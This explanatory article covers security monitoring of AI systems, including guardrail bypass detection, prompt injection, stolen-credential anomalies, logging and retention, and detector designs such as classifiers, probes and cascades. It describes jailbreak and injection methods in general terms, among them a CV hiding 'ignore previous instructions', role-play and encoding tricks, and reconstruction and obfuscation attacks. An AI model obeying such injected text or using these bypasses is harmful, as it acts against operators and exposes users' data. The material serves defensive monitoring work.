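# Security monitoring of AI systems: detecting guardrail bypass and anomalous access, alerting on-call staff, and assigning responsibility

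## What is being monitored, and by whom

Security monitoring of an AI system means continuously watching its use for signs of abuse. Organisations look for people trying to bypass the limits a model's makers have set, and for people using accounts or keys in ways the rightful owners would not, often after stealing them. Monitoring includes the records an organisation keeps, the software that searches them and sends warnings, and the people who act on those warnings.

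Two organisations usually share the work of monitoring an AI system. The provider builds a model or offers it as a service, and the deployer uses that model in its own product or work. The running example is an invented retailer with a support assistant on its website. The assistant handles one million exchanges a day (an exchange is a customer's message and the reply) and can read order records, which include customers' names, addresses and purchases. The retailer wrote the assistant's instructions and connected it to the order database. The provider trained the underlying model and runs it on its own computers.

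### Guardrails and attempts to get past them

A guardrail is a safeguard that limits what an AI system will say or do. The provider builds some guardrails into the model by training it to decline dangerous requests. Others operate outside the model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic about one of its Claude models, describes a large role for classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs during the exchange and block the harmful ones. The retailer would add its own guardrails, such as an instruction to discuss only orders and products, and a rule in the database software that allows access only to the logged-in customer's records.

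A bypass attempt is an input, or a series of inputs, meant to get an AI system past its guardrails. A successful one is often called a jailbreak. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists common techniques such as asking the model to play a character who ignores the rules, writing the request in a code that the model can read but its safety training did not cover, and starting with innocent questions that lead to the forbidden one over several turns. The stakes vary widely. For Anthropic's model, the worry is help with cyberattacks. A shop may worry more about cases like the one in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025), where a customer named Chris Bakke got a car dealer's chatbot to offer a car for $1 by telling it to agree with anything customers said and to call each reply a legally binding offer.

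Prompt injection means placing instructions in what a model reads so that it acts against the wishes of its operator or user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The recruiter never sees the line, and the model may follow it. David C thinks this weakness may never be completely fixed, because a language model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next. A database can keep commands apart from data, but the model has no firm boundary between the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's.

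The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" are used loosely. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services*, a catalogue of warnings from the company's cloud security product, describes a jailbreak as something an attacker does by "direct prompt injection". NIST uses that phrase for users whose messages compete with the application designer's instructions. Willison (2024), a software developer, complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. The two can also occur together, since text hidden in a document can contain a jailbreak.

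The most important thing for monitoring to establish is who wrote the offending text. In an ordinary bypass attempt, the user wrote it, so the account that sent it belongs to the suspect. But a third party may also have hidden the text in a document or web page, and NIST notes that the user is then often the one harmed. A security team that suspends the account behind every suspicious exchange will therefore suspend some victims too.

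### Why blocking an attempt is not the same as noticing it

An organisation can stop an attempt to bypass a guardrail without learning that it happened. If the retailer's assistant refuses to give someone another customer's address and nobody hears of it, the same person can try forty more wordings overnight, and one of them may work. A detector can also pick up an attempt that nothing stops. Microsoft has a separate alert for each situation. The security operations centre (SOC), the team that receives and investigates an organisation's security alerts, gets one alert when a filter blocks a jailbreak attempt and another when the filter detects an attempt but lets it through, either because of the customer's settings or because the detection had low confidence.

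AI systems need monitoring as well as blocking because blocking does not always work. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks. In May 2025 it divided its work to stop models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons into three tasks: making the model harder to jailbreak, detecting jailbreaks when they occur, and using what it learns to improve the defences. It uses classifiers for blocking, and for detection it added automated analysis outside the live exchange, rewards for researchers who report weaknesses, and partnerships with firms that track attackers. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it succeeds, so a run of failed attempts to use a system's tools may also reveal an attack in its early stages.

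In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way round the guardrails of Claude Fable 5 and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. Anthropic judged the bypass minor, since weaker models could find the same flaws, but the US government imposed export controls, and the company withdrew the model from all users for nearly three weeks. Anthropic also trained a new classifier to block the technique, which it could do only because someone had found and reported the bypass. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests than before.

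In practice, the two jobs often rely on the same component. Microsoft's *Overview* of the product warns that its prompt-based alerts depend on the content filter. A customer who removes the filter because it annoys users may unexpectedly lose the alerts too.

### Why a valid credential passes the login check

Attempts to bypass guardrails show up in the text users write. Someone using a stolen account may write ordinary-looking text, so detecting the theft requires evidence other than the text.

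Authentication is how a service checks who is making a request. A person types a password, perhaps followed by a code from a phone. The service then gives the browser a session token, a long string that the browser sends with each later request so that the person doesn't have to log in every time. Programs commonly use an API key, a similar string that a developer creates once and stores in the program's settings. A service account is an identity for a program instead of a person; the retailer's assistant would use one to read the order database.

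Many of these strings are what *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines as "bearer tokens". Anyone who holds such a token can use it in any way that any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A thief who copies a session token therefore doesn't need the password or the phone code, because the real owner has already entered both. If the token is valid, the server accepts the thief's request unless it also checks something else, such as the network address or the device.

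Thieves collect these credentials in bulk, using malware that copies whatever a browser has saved. Okta, which sells login software and so has a commercial interest in the subject, examined one batch that criminals gave away on 2 August 2026. It covered 5,871 infected computers. Okta found 561 distinct login tokens for Anthropic's services, of which 164 had not expired, and 24 working API keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI and two other AI services. An unexpired token may still be useless if the service has cancelled it, so at most 164 of the tokens would have worked. Okta also cites an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in AI credits through one stolen key.

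Since the credential is genuine, a monitor has to look at how somebody uses it. An access anomaly is a login, key use or usage pattern that departs from what is normal for that account or system. Microsoft's alert for such anomalies detects changes in network address, in the software making the request and in the method of authentication. The company acknowledges that valid requests can trigger it. For example, if the retailer moved its assistant to a new data centre, every legitimate request would come from an unfamiliar address.

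### Flags, alerts and incidents

Monitoring has a few specialized terms. The examples below assume that the retailer tests a detector on 1,050 messages that its staff have already sorted by hand into 1,000 harmless ones and 50 bypass attempts.

| Term | Meaning | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | A component that scores a request, response, session or login for signs of misuse | A small model gives each customer message a score from 0 to 1 |
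| Threshold | The score above which a detector flags a case | With a threshold of 0.8, a message scoring 0.85 gets a flag and one scoring 0.6 does not |
| False-positive rate | The share of harmless cases that a detector flags | It flags 10 of the 1,000 harmless messages: 1% |
| True-positive rate | The share of harmful cases that a detector flags | It flags 40 of the 50 bypass attempts: 80% |
| Precision | The share of flagged cases that are harmful | Of its 50 flags, 40 fall on real attempts: 80% |
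| Alert | A notice, produced from one or more flags, that asks a person or program to act | Five flags on one account in ten minutes send a notice to the security team |
| Incident | An event that the organisation judges to have caused or threatened harm, and handles under a response procedure | The team finds that the assistant disclosed a stranger's address, and opens a case |

Precision, unlike the two rates above it, depends on how common attacks are. Nearly one test message in twenty was an attack, but the share would be far smaller among the retailer's million daily exchanges, so the same detector would have much lower precision there, even with the same error rates.

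A stricter threshold lets fewer harmful requests through but frustrates more legitimate users. Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests it believes are harmless, as a "safety margin", and made that margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It later adjusted the model's biology safeguards to block many fewer benign requests.

### What each organisation can see

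The provider's great advantage is that it sees traffic from many businesses. If forty businesses that use the same model each receive a new bypass technique once, each has only one strange message in its logs, but the provider has all forty and can recognise a pattern. The provider can also follow up leads from elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigators work from their own detection tools, partner organisations and public sources, and ban the accounts they find to be involved.

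A provider can also look inside the model. As a language model processes text, it produces activations, large arrays of numbers that represent the text internally. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that activations carry signals strong and consistent enough to detect jailbreak prompts across several families of models. A probe is a small detector that reads activations while the model runs. The retailer could not build one, because the provider sends it finished text and no activations. It could build one if it ran a model with downloadable weights on its own machines, but then it would not see other companies' traffic.

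The provider knows much less about the people typing, because the retailer's million exchanges all reach it under one customer, the retailer. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that deployers attach a safety identifier to each request. This is a stable code for the individual user, which the deployer scrambles so that it does not reveal a name or email address. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which cover its models with the strongest hacking abilities, a whole organisation that sends no identifiers can temporarily lose access if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If the retailer used such a model without identifiers, one persistent troublemaker could take its assistant offline for everybody. If an organisation does send identifiers, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings.

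The deployer sees only its own application, but in more detail than the provider does. The retailer knows who has logged in, what that person has bought, which records the assistant opened and which tools it used. If a customer politely asks for the delivery address on someone else's order, nothing in the wording gives the provider grounds for flagging the request, but the retailer can compare the order number with the account and see the problem at once. Microsoft sells deployers alerts that draw on this kind of knowledge, including one for when an application uses a tool in an unexpected way and one for when its answers contain a type of sensitive data that has not appeared in them before.

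### From record to outcome

The retailer and the provider each record what passes through their systems. Detectors score those records and flag cases that exceed a threshold. Software turns the flags into alerts and sends them to the SOC or, if they are urgent, to the on-call responder, the person who must answer alerts during that shift. The responder works out what happened, decides with colleagues whether it amounts to an incident, and may block an account, cancel a key or switch the assistant off. The accountable owner, who is seldom the responder, is the one person or body that must answer for an AI risk incident to customers, regulators and the organisation's leadership.

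## What is recorded about each request

Monitoring can find only what was recorded. If the retailer logs every question customers ask its assistant but not which customer asked it, it cannot later find all the questions one customer asked. The retailer has to choose which fields to log before it knows what kind of attack it will be looking for.

The table shows one record from the assistant. A customer asked for the delivery address on someone else's order, and the rule in the database software blocked its release.

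| Field | Value in this record | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 December 2026, 21:14:07 UTC | Match the request with events in other systems |
| Request ID | req_58c1 | Find the same request in the provider's alerts |
| End user | cust_7f3a | Find everything else this customer asked |
| Account or key | Assistant's service account, key ending 9Q2 | Know which key to cancel |
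| Network address | 203.0.113.24 | See whether the customer is in a familiar place |
| Client program | Retailer's phone app, version 8.2 | Tell the app from a script |
| Prompt | "What's the delivery address for order 88213? It's a gift for my brother." | Judge what the customer wanted |
| Response | An apology, and an offer to help with the customer's own orders | Check whether anything leaked |
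| Guardrail verdicts | Prompt detector: 0.12, below the threshold of 0.8. Database rule: refused | See which guardrail worked |
| Tool calls | Order lookup, number 88213 | See what the assistant tried to do |
| Data retrieved | None | Work out whose data got out |
| Tokens used | 1,140 in, 60 out | Spot unusual use |

The prompt's score is low, but the tool call and the refused lookup suggest a problem. One such record may only mean that the customer mistyped an order number, but forty from the same customer in an evening would be hard to explain that way.

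Token counts help detect a different kind of abuse. Tokens are the chunks of text, often a word or part of one, that a model processes and that providers bill for. *New innovations to protect custom AI applications with Defender for Cloud*, a Microsoft blog post (Shiran_H, 2025), describes "wallet attacks", in which someone runs up a company's bill with prompts that look innocent. Filtering individual prompts won't catch these attacks, but the usage figures will jump.

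The request ID connects the retailer's records with the provider's. The alert format in OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* includes the time, the model, the request ID and a broad category such as "potentially unintended data access", but none of the prompt or the response. To learn what the customer typed, the retailer has to look up that ID in its own log.

### How a user's identity reaches the model service

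The retailer's customers never contact the provider directly. A question travels like this:

1. A customer logs in, and the retailer's server matches the session token to a customer account.
2. The customer types a question. The browser sends it to the retailer's server with the token, so the server knows the account, the network address and the browser.
3. The server writes a new request to the model service, containing the assistant's instructions, the question and the retailer's own API key.
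4. The model service checks the key and answers. It has seen the retailer's key and the address of the retailer's server, but nothing that identifies the customer.

The server can fix this by adding the customer's identity to the new request. Swift (2025), in *Defender for AI services*, calls this "context propagation". In Microsoft's version, the developer adds an object named UserSecurityContext, with fields for the end user's ID, the user's network address and the application's name. Microsoft's security product then shows those details in any alert about the request. For OpenAI's safety identifier, OpenAI's *Safety best practices* tells developers to hash the username or email address, which means running it through a function that always turns the same input into the same meaningless string. If a visitor has not logged in, the developer can send a session ID instead. Anthropic's *User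 Profiles* explains that a business can create a profile for each of its end customers and send the profile's ID with a request.

Without any of these, all the retailer's customers appear under one key. Suppose the provider flags forty bypass attempts in a day among the retailer's million exchanges. They may come from one person trying forty wordings, whom the retailer could block. They may also come from forty customers who each sent the same odd text once, perhaps because they copied a trick from social media, or because someone planted instructions in a product description that the assistant reads. Blocking customers would then be the wrong response, but an investigator who sees only the key cannot tell which happened. Middlemen can cause the same problem. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, warns that requests without a user field share a single identity for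 the whole account.

Errors in passing on the user's identity can also go unnoticed. All of Microsoft's fields are optional, and a request still succeeds if a developer misspells a field's name. The retailer might discover the mistake months later, when an alert arrives with no user listed. It could check sooner by triggering an alert on purpose. Swift describes a test program that safely triggers three kinds, including one for a jailbreak. OpenAI's identifiers do not carry over between its interfaces, so if the retailer added a voice assistant, its developers would have to send them there too.

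A badly chosen identifier can be worse than none. OpenAI can block a single identifier from its models, but says it cannot currently unblock one. If the retailer sent the word "guest" for every visitor who had not logged in, one abusive visitor could get all of them blocked permanently. Microsoft also asks developers to keep sensitive personal information out of the user ID, yet the sample code in Journey of the Geek's *Defender for AI and User Context* puts an email address there. The address lets an analyst see immediately whom to contact, but it also reveals the person's identity to the model service. Hashing the address gives only limited protection, because anyone with a list of email addresses can hash each one and look for a match. A random customer number avoids this problem, provided the retailer keeps the list that links numbers to people.

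The identity in a request is also only a claim by whoever holds the key. Anthropic says it does not verify the details in its user profiles. A thief who stole the retailer's key could leave the field empty or invent a customer. But if the retailer's own software always fills in the field correctly, an empty or impossible value is a sign that someone else has the key.

### Prompt text as evidence in alerts

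An analyst who receives an alert usually wants to see what the user wrote. Microsoft can include the suspicious parts of the prompt or response in the alert, but only if the business has turned on two settings. According to Microsoft's *Enable threat protection for AI services*, an administrator first turns on the AI services plan for the subscription, the unit in which a business manages its Microsoft cloud services, and then turns on "Enable user prompt evidence" in the plan's settings. If the retailer turned on only the plan, it would still get alerts, but without any text from the prompt or response.

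Shiran_H illustrates the value of that evidence with the chatbot of Contoso Outdoors, a fictional company. A user has got the chatbot to reveal a password or similar secret from the company's internal data. The alert shows the prompt and the response, with the secret blacked out and its type named. The analyst can see from the application's name that something is wrong, because this chatbot should not handle secrets. The alert also includes the user's identity and network address, so the analyst knows whom to contact or block. It names the data store that held the secret, so the analyst can have the secret removed and cancelled.

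Shiran_H adds that companies rarely store such prompts anywhere else. The post cites no survey to support this, and Microsoft sells the product. But if it is true of a given company, that company has text only for the attacks its detectors caught, because a missed attack raises no alert and so leaves no evidence to review. Microsoft also scans only text, not images or audio, so the product would not read instructions a customer put in a screenshot.

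A business that wants to keep all its prompts and responses can send them to Purview, Microsoft's data-management product, which needs a separate licence. In Purview, too, the full set of data-security policies works only for requests that include the user's identity.

This kind of monitoring reduces privacy and costs money. In August 2025, Microsoft's list price for the AI plan was $0.0008 per 1,000 tokens. If every exchange used 1,200 tokens, like the one in the sample record, the retailer would pay about $960 a day.

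### How long providers keep prompts, and who can read them

Prompts to a shop's AI assistant contain names, addresses and complaints, and prompts at a hospital or law firm contain much more sensitive information. Many businesses therefore want the provider to keep as little as possible. Some sign a zero-retention contract, which requires the provider to discard each prompt after processing it.

OpenAI sets out its terms in its guide for developers, and Anthropic does so in *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and *API and data retention*. In early December 2026, the terms for businesses that reach the models through an API (the interface that programs use) were these:

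| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard terms | Keeps logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days | Deletes prompts and responses within 30 days |
| Reasons to keep text longer | The law requires it, or it is reasonably necessary to protect OpenAI's services or other people from harm | The law requires it, or a classifier has flagged the text: up to 2 years for the text and 7 years for the classifier's scores |
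| Zero retention, for approved customers | Leaves prompts and responses out of the logs | Does not store prompts or responses after returning the answer |
| Exceptions to zero retention | Keeps images that may show child sexual abuse. May also withdraw the arrangement for a particular model and customer, after written notice | May keep flagged text for up to 2 years. Requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models |

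Thirty days is a maximum at both companies. Anthropic says that, except for its most capable models, it does not keep conversation text by default, so the retailer cannot count on the provider having last week's prompts. Zero retention does not cover every feature. At both companies, files that customers upload to the provider's file store can stay there until someone deletes them, regardless of the contract's terms for prompts.

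Anthropic requires 30-day retention for Claude Fable 5 and its successors, and for the restricted Mythos models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, none of its staff can read the retained text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. OpenAI staff cannot review the text of zero-retention customers. However, if OpenAI withdraws zero retention to investigate a severe risk, it may keep the text that its classifiers flag, and people may read it.

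### The arguments over keeping the text

Anthropic argues for keeping prompts because some attacks can't be detected from a single prompt. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that thieves have used stolen business credentials to misuse its models, and that this is hard to detect without monitoring traffic over time. Stored text also lets a person check whether a flag was a mistake. When researchers discover a new bypass technique, an organisation can search its stored prompts for earlier uses of it.

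One reason to keep only metadata (times, identities, scores and token counts) and not the text is that a store of a million conversations a day is a tempting target for thieves. Anthropic's customers also told it that rules restrict who may see material such as privileged legal documents, and that letting another company hold their data means notifying their own customers and rewriting contracts. Metadata is enough to catch some abuse, including the wallet attacks that Shiran_H describes. Even under zero retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers so that it can enforce its rules. But an analyst cannot tell from a score why a classifier flagged a request, and nobody can run a better classifier on text that no longer exists.

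Anthropic's 30-day rule and OpenAI's new system, Private Safety Processing, both rely on stored text, although Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted them in August 2026. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) accepts that some serious risks show up only across several interactions. Its system keeps the text on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer holds. Automated systems search the text, and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic soon announced a similar arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, to be introduced in phases from autumn 2026. Until it is ready, under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible businesses can get temporary zero retention on the Fable models for their internal applications,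 which may not include a public assistant like the retailer's.

Both companies now think somebody should keep the text for a while, and both are willing to let the customer keep it. Neither announcement says how many attacks stored text has revealed that metadata would have missed, so the benefit is hard to judge. Anthropic's arrangement clearly adds work for the customer, whose own staff receive the flags. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must find people to deal with them.

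The retailer faces the same choice about its own log, and it can treat the fields differently. It might keep the metadata for a year, the text for 30 days, and the text of flagged exchanges until it has closed the case. If it discovered an attack six weeks late, it could still identify the customer responsible and the orders the assistant had looked up, but it could not recover what the customer had said. The retailer could also use software to replace card numbers and addresses with placeholders before storing the text. If the software replaced every order number with the same placeholder, though, the sample record would lose the detail that exposes the customer. Giving each order number its own consistent code would hide the number and still let an analyst see that two records concern the same order.

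## How detectors recognise a bypass attempt

Detectors differ greatly in how much compute they need. Among those that read text, fixed rules need the least, followed by trained classifiers, then classifiers that read the response together with its prompt, and usually large language models used as judges need the most. Probes also need very little compute, but only an organisation that runs the model itself can use them.

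### Text rules and trained classifiers

A text rule matches a fixed pattern. The retailer could flag every customer message that contains both "ignore" and "previous instructions", and one ordinary server could easily check a million messages a day. Anyone can read the rule and see why it flagged a message. But the rule misses the same request when it is phrased differently or written in another language, and it flags a customer who writes "Please ignore my previous instructions and deliver to my office."

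A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a pair that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with weapons. The team first wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permitted explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbade explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote requests and answers for each category, and software translated and rephrased them and disguised some with known jailbreak techniques. The team made the classifiers by fine-tuning language models on these examples, which means training existing models further on one narrow task. The team can cover a new threat by editing the constitution and generating new examples.

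One classifier in the pair read the prompt. The other read the response as the model wrote it and updated its score after every token. A chat service shows words as the model produces them and cannot take them back, so this classifier had to predict from the start of a response whether the whole response would be harmful.

The researchers tested the pair on kinds of jailbreak attempt that they had kept out of its training. The guarded model refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model alone. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more computing. Anthropic had also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype, offering rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success was due to a fault in the surrounding software,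 which kept sending text for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged it.

### Reading the response together with its prompt

A classifier given only the assistant's responses cannot detect harm that depends on the customer's question. For example, the reply "Yes, that's right" from the retailer's assistant is harmless unless the customer has just asked whether a named stranger lives at 14 Elm Road.

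Attackers exploited the same gap in Anthropic's pair of classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two classes of attack. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters a forbidden request through harmless-looking material, and the model reassembles it. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* mentions a jailbreak that used "food flavorings" as a code for chemical reagents, so that the response looked innocent to anyone who had not read the prompt.

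Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of difficult science questions, but it scored 32.3% and 49% under two attacks of this type. The gap between the two attack scores worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

Their answer was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then monitors the response in the context of that prompt. Testers attacking the older pair found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. They found 2 in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier, less than half the rate, although two is a small number to base a rate on. A weakness counted as serious if one attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The exchange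 classifier needed 50% more compute than the pair because a larger model had to read every response.

### Asking a language model to judge

An organisation can also use a general-purpose language model as a judge, without training a detector, by giving it a written policy and a conversation and asking whether the conversation breaks the policy. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, name this as one of the two common ways to monitor a model, alongside probes. This method would suit the retailer, which could set up a judge in an afternoon and change the policy by editing a sentence.

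The main drawback is cost, since checking all traffic with a comparably capable model could double the bill, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A capable judge also makes many mistakes. In their tests at Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.6% of short requests for help with cyberattacks and flagged 14% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. Eight other versions of the judge's instructions brought no significant improvement. Partly for this reason, Sharma and colleagues preferred fine-tuning, because the team can train the classifier on weaknesses that testers find and a specialised model can be smaller.

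### How a probe works

A text classifier has to process the whole conversation again. A probe avoids this by reusing the activations that the model has already produced. The simplest kind, a linear probe, does the following calculation at each token:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here a₁ to aₙ are the model's activations at that token, often many thousands of numbers. Training sets the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b. An activation that tends to be higher in harmful exchanges gets a positive weight. The sum z, called a logit, can be any number, and the second line converts it into a score between 0 and 1. A logit of 3 gives a score of 0.95, and a logit of −3 gives 0.05.

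A linear probe takes very little computing. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that one reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's downloadable models, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 20,000 times as many.

A probe that scores every token has many chances to be wrong, and a single flag stops the response. Cunningham and colleagues therefore train their probe on the average logit over 16 neighbouring tokens:

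z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose that fifteen tokens each have a logit of −3 and a sixteenth has a logit of 10. Without smoothing, the sixteenth token would score almost 1, and the detector would cut off a harmless answer. Averaging the sixteen logits gives about −2.2, which corresponds to a score of 0.10. A harmful passage raises the logits of many tokens in a row, so its average rises too. In live use, the team instead uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the software then has to store only one number per response.

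The training labels cause another difficulty because they apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may open with the same polite words as a harmless one, and if every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to score those words at around 0.5. The researchers instead weight each token in proportion to the exponential of its smoothed logit, so the tokens that already look most suspicious count most. The polite opening of a harmful exchange then has little effect on training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange is penalised heavily. Leaving out either the smoothing or the weighting let more recorded attacks through. With both, and with activations from all the model's layers, the probe missed about 1.4% of those attacks.

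A probe works only with the model it was trained on, because another model's activations mean different things. Even an update to the same model can make the probe less accurate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) adds that a probe with a nearly perfect score in an offline test may have learned a shortcut, such as a feature of style that the test attacks happen to share, rather than how to recognise malicious content.

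### Cascades

A cascade combines a cheap detector with a costly one. In the version that Kramár and colleagues use, the cheap detector has two thresholds:

- If the score is at or below the lower threshold, the system accepts the request.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags it.
- If the score falls between them, the costlier detector decides.

The retailer could use a small text classifier with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.95, followed by a prompted language model. Suppose 940,000 of its million daily exchanges score 0.2 or less and 500 score 0.95 or more. The language model would then read only the other 59,500. The lower threshold has to be low because an attack that scores below it never reaches the language model, which is the better detector. A low threshold is acceptable because a harmless message that scores between the two thresholds gets a second check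 rather than an immediate refusal.

If the cheap detector costs c₁ per exchange, the expensive one costs c₂, and a share f of the traffic reaches the second stage, the average cost is c₁ + f × c₂. A wider middle band raises f. To choose the band, Kramár and colleagues start with the language model classifying every exchange. They then reassign cases to the probe from both ends of the score range, each time choosing those that add the least error per call saved. Some of these moves reduce the error, because the probe correctly classifies cases that the language model gets wrong, so a cascade can be more accurate than the language model alone.

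OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a five-stage chain that the company uses to watch for misbehaviour by its own models. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews cases, an AI agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally people.

### Anthropic's production system

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade without probes. A small exchange classifier checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger classifier, which needed about three times as much compute. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that, so reducing its compute would save the most.

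In the final system, announced in January 2026, a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 screens each exchange. The probe has a single threshold, so it can clear an exchange alone but cannot block one. When its score exceeds the threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The system then decides based on the sum of 0.55 times the probe's logit and 0.45 times the classifier's. On live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the system averages about 0.055 units of compute per exchange, an eighth of the earlier figure.

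The team combines the two logits because the probe and the text classifier tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less closely than those of two text classifiers, and together they missed fewer attacks than either did alone. The classifier also compensates for the probe, which flagged more harmless scientific requests in the team's tests.

The paper compares four designs:

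| Design | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair: separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system: probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's headline figure is a 40-fold cut in computation relative to the single exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four systems. Relative to the older pair, the final system's cut is about 29-fold.

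The 0.05% flag rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment in December 2025, a test in which the system scored real traffic alongside the live service. The paper compares this rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported. At the retailer's volume, the lower rate would mean 500 refused exchanges a day instead of 3,800. But Anthropic's newer version of the older pair refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement over 0.38% did not come from the probe or the cascade. Both intermediate designs refused less traffic than the final one.

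Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the final system, over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, after 30 hours of work. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that got answers to all eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. This is good evidence that Anthropic's changes, which made the system much cheaper to run, did not make it noticeably easier to break, but weak evidence that the probe made it harder. At the rate for the cascade without probes, testers would have found fewer than two serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts.

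The testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak also does not show that none exists. Those who attacked the cascade without probes found none either, but experts working outside the reward programme did find one, with considerable effort and automated tools. Anthropic also gets this kind of outside help from governments. According to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both institutes examined several versions of its classifiers before deployment.

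### Google DeepMind's probes and very long prompts

Kramár and colleagues used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to classify because defenders ask much the same questions as attackers. The probes ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, examined only the prompt, and were trained mostly on short prompts. Because Gemini can accept about a million tokens, the team also tested the probes on attack requests hidden in large amounts of ordinary code. In another test, an AI model rewrote attack requests to disguise them.

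The table shows five of the sixteen detectors they compared.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the whole prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 38.5% | 82.1% |
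| Probe the team selected | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a prompted judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The linear probe missed nearly every long attack because it averaged over the whole prompt. A 50-token request among 900,000 tokens makes up less than 0.01% of that average. Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution, but then any of the 900,000 tokens could trigger a false alarm. The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so a short attack can stand out and a single stray token has less effect. Training a probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

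When Kramár and colleagues combined their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade, the error was lower than for Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. However, the margins of error are wide enough that the gain in accuracy may be due to chance. Their measure of error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, since nearly all real requests are harmless. By that measure, the selected probe on its own comes close to Flash, even though it missed twice as many of the disguised attacks and 26% of attacks that built up over several turns, against 14% for Flash.

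The researchers say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. Attackers may not need to adapt, because only one of the sixteen detectors missed fewer than 1% of a collection of publicly known jailbreaks, and it flagged 44% of harmless long prompts.

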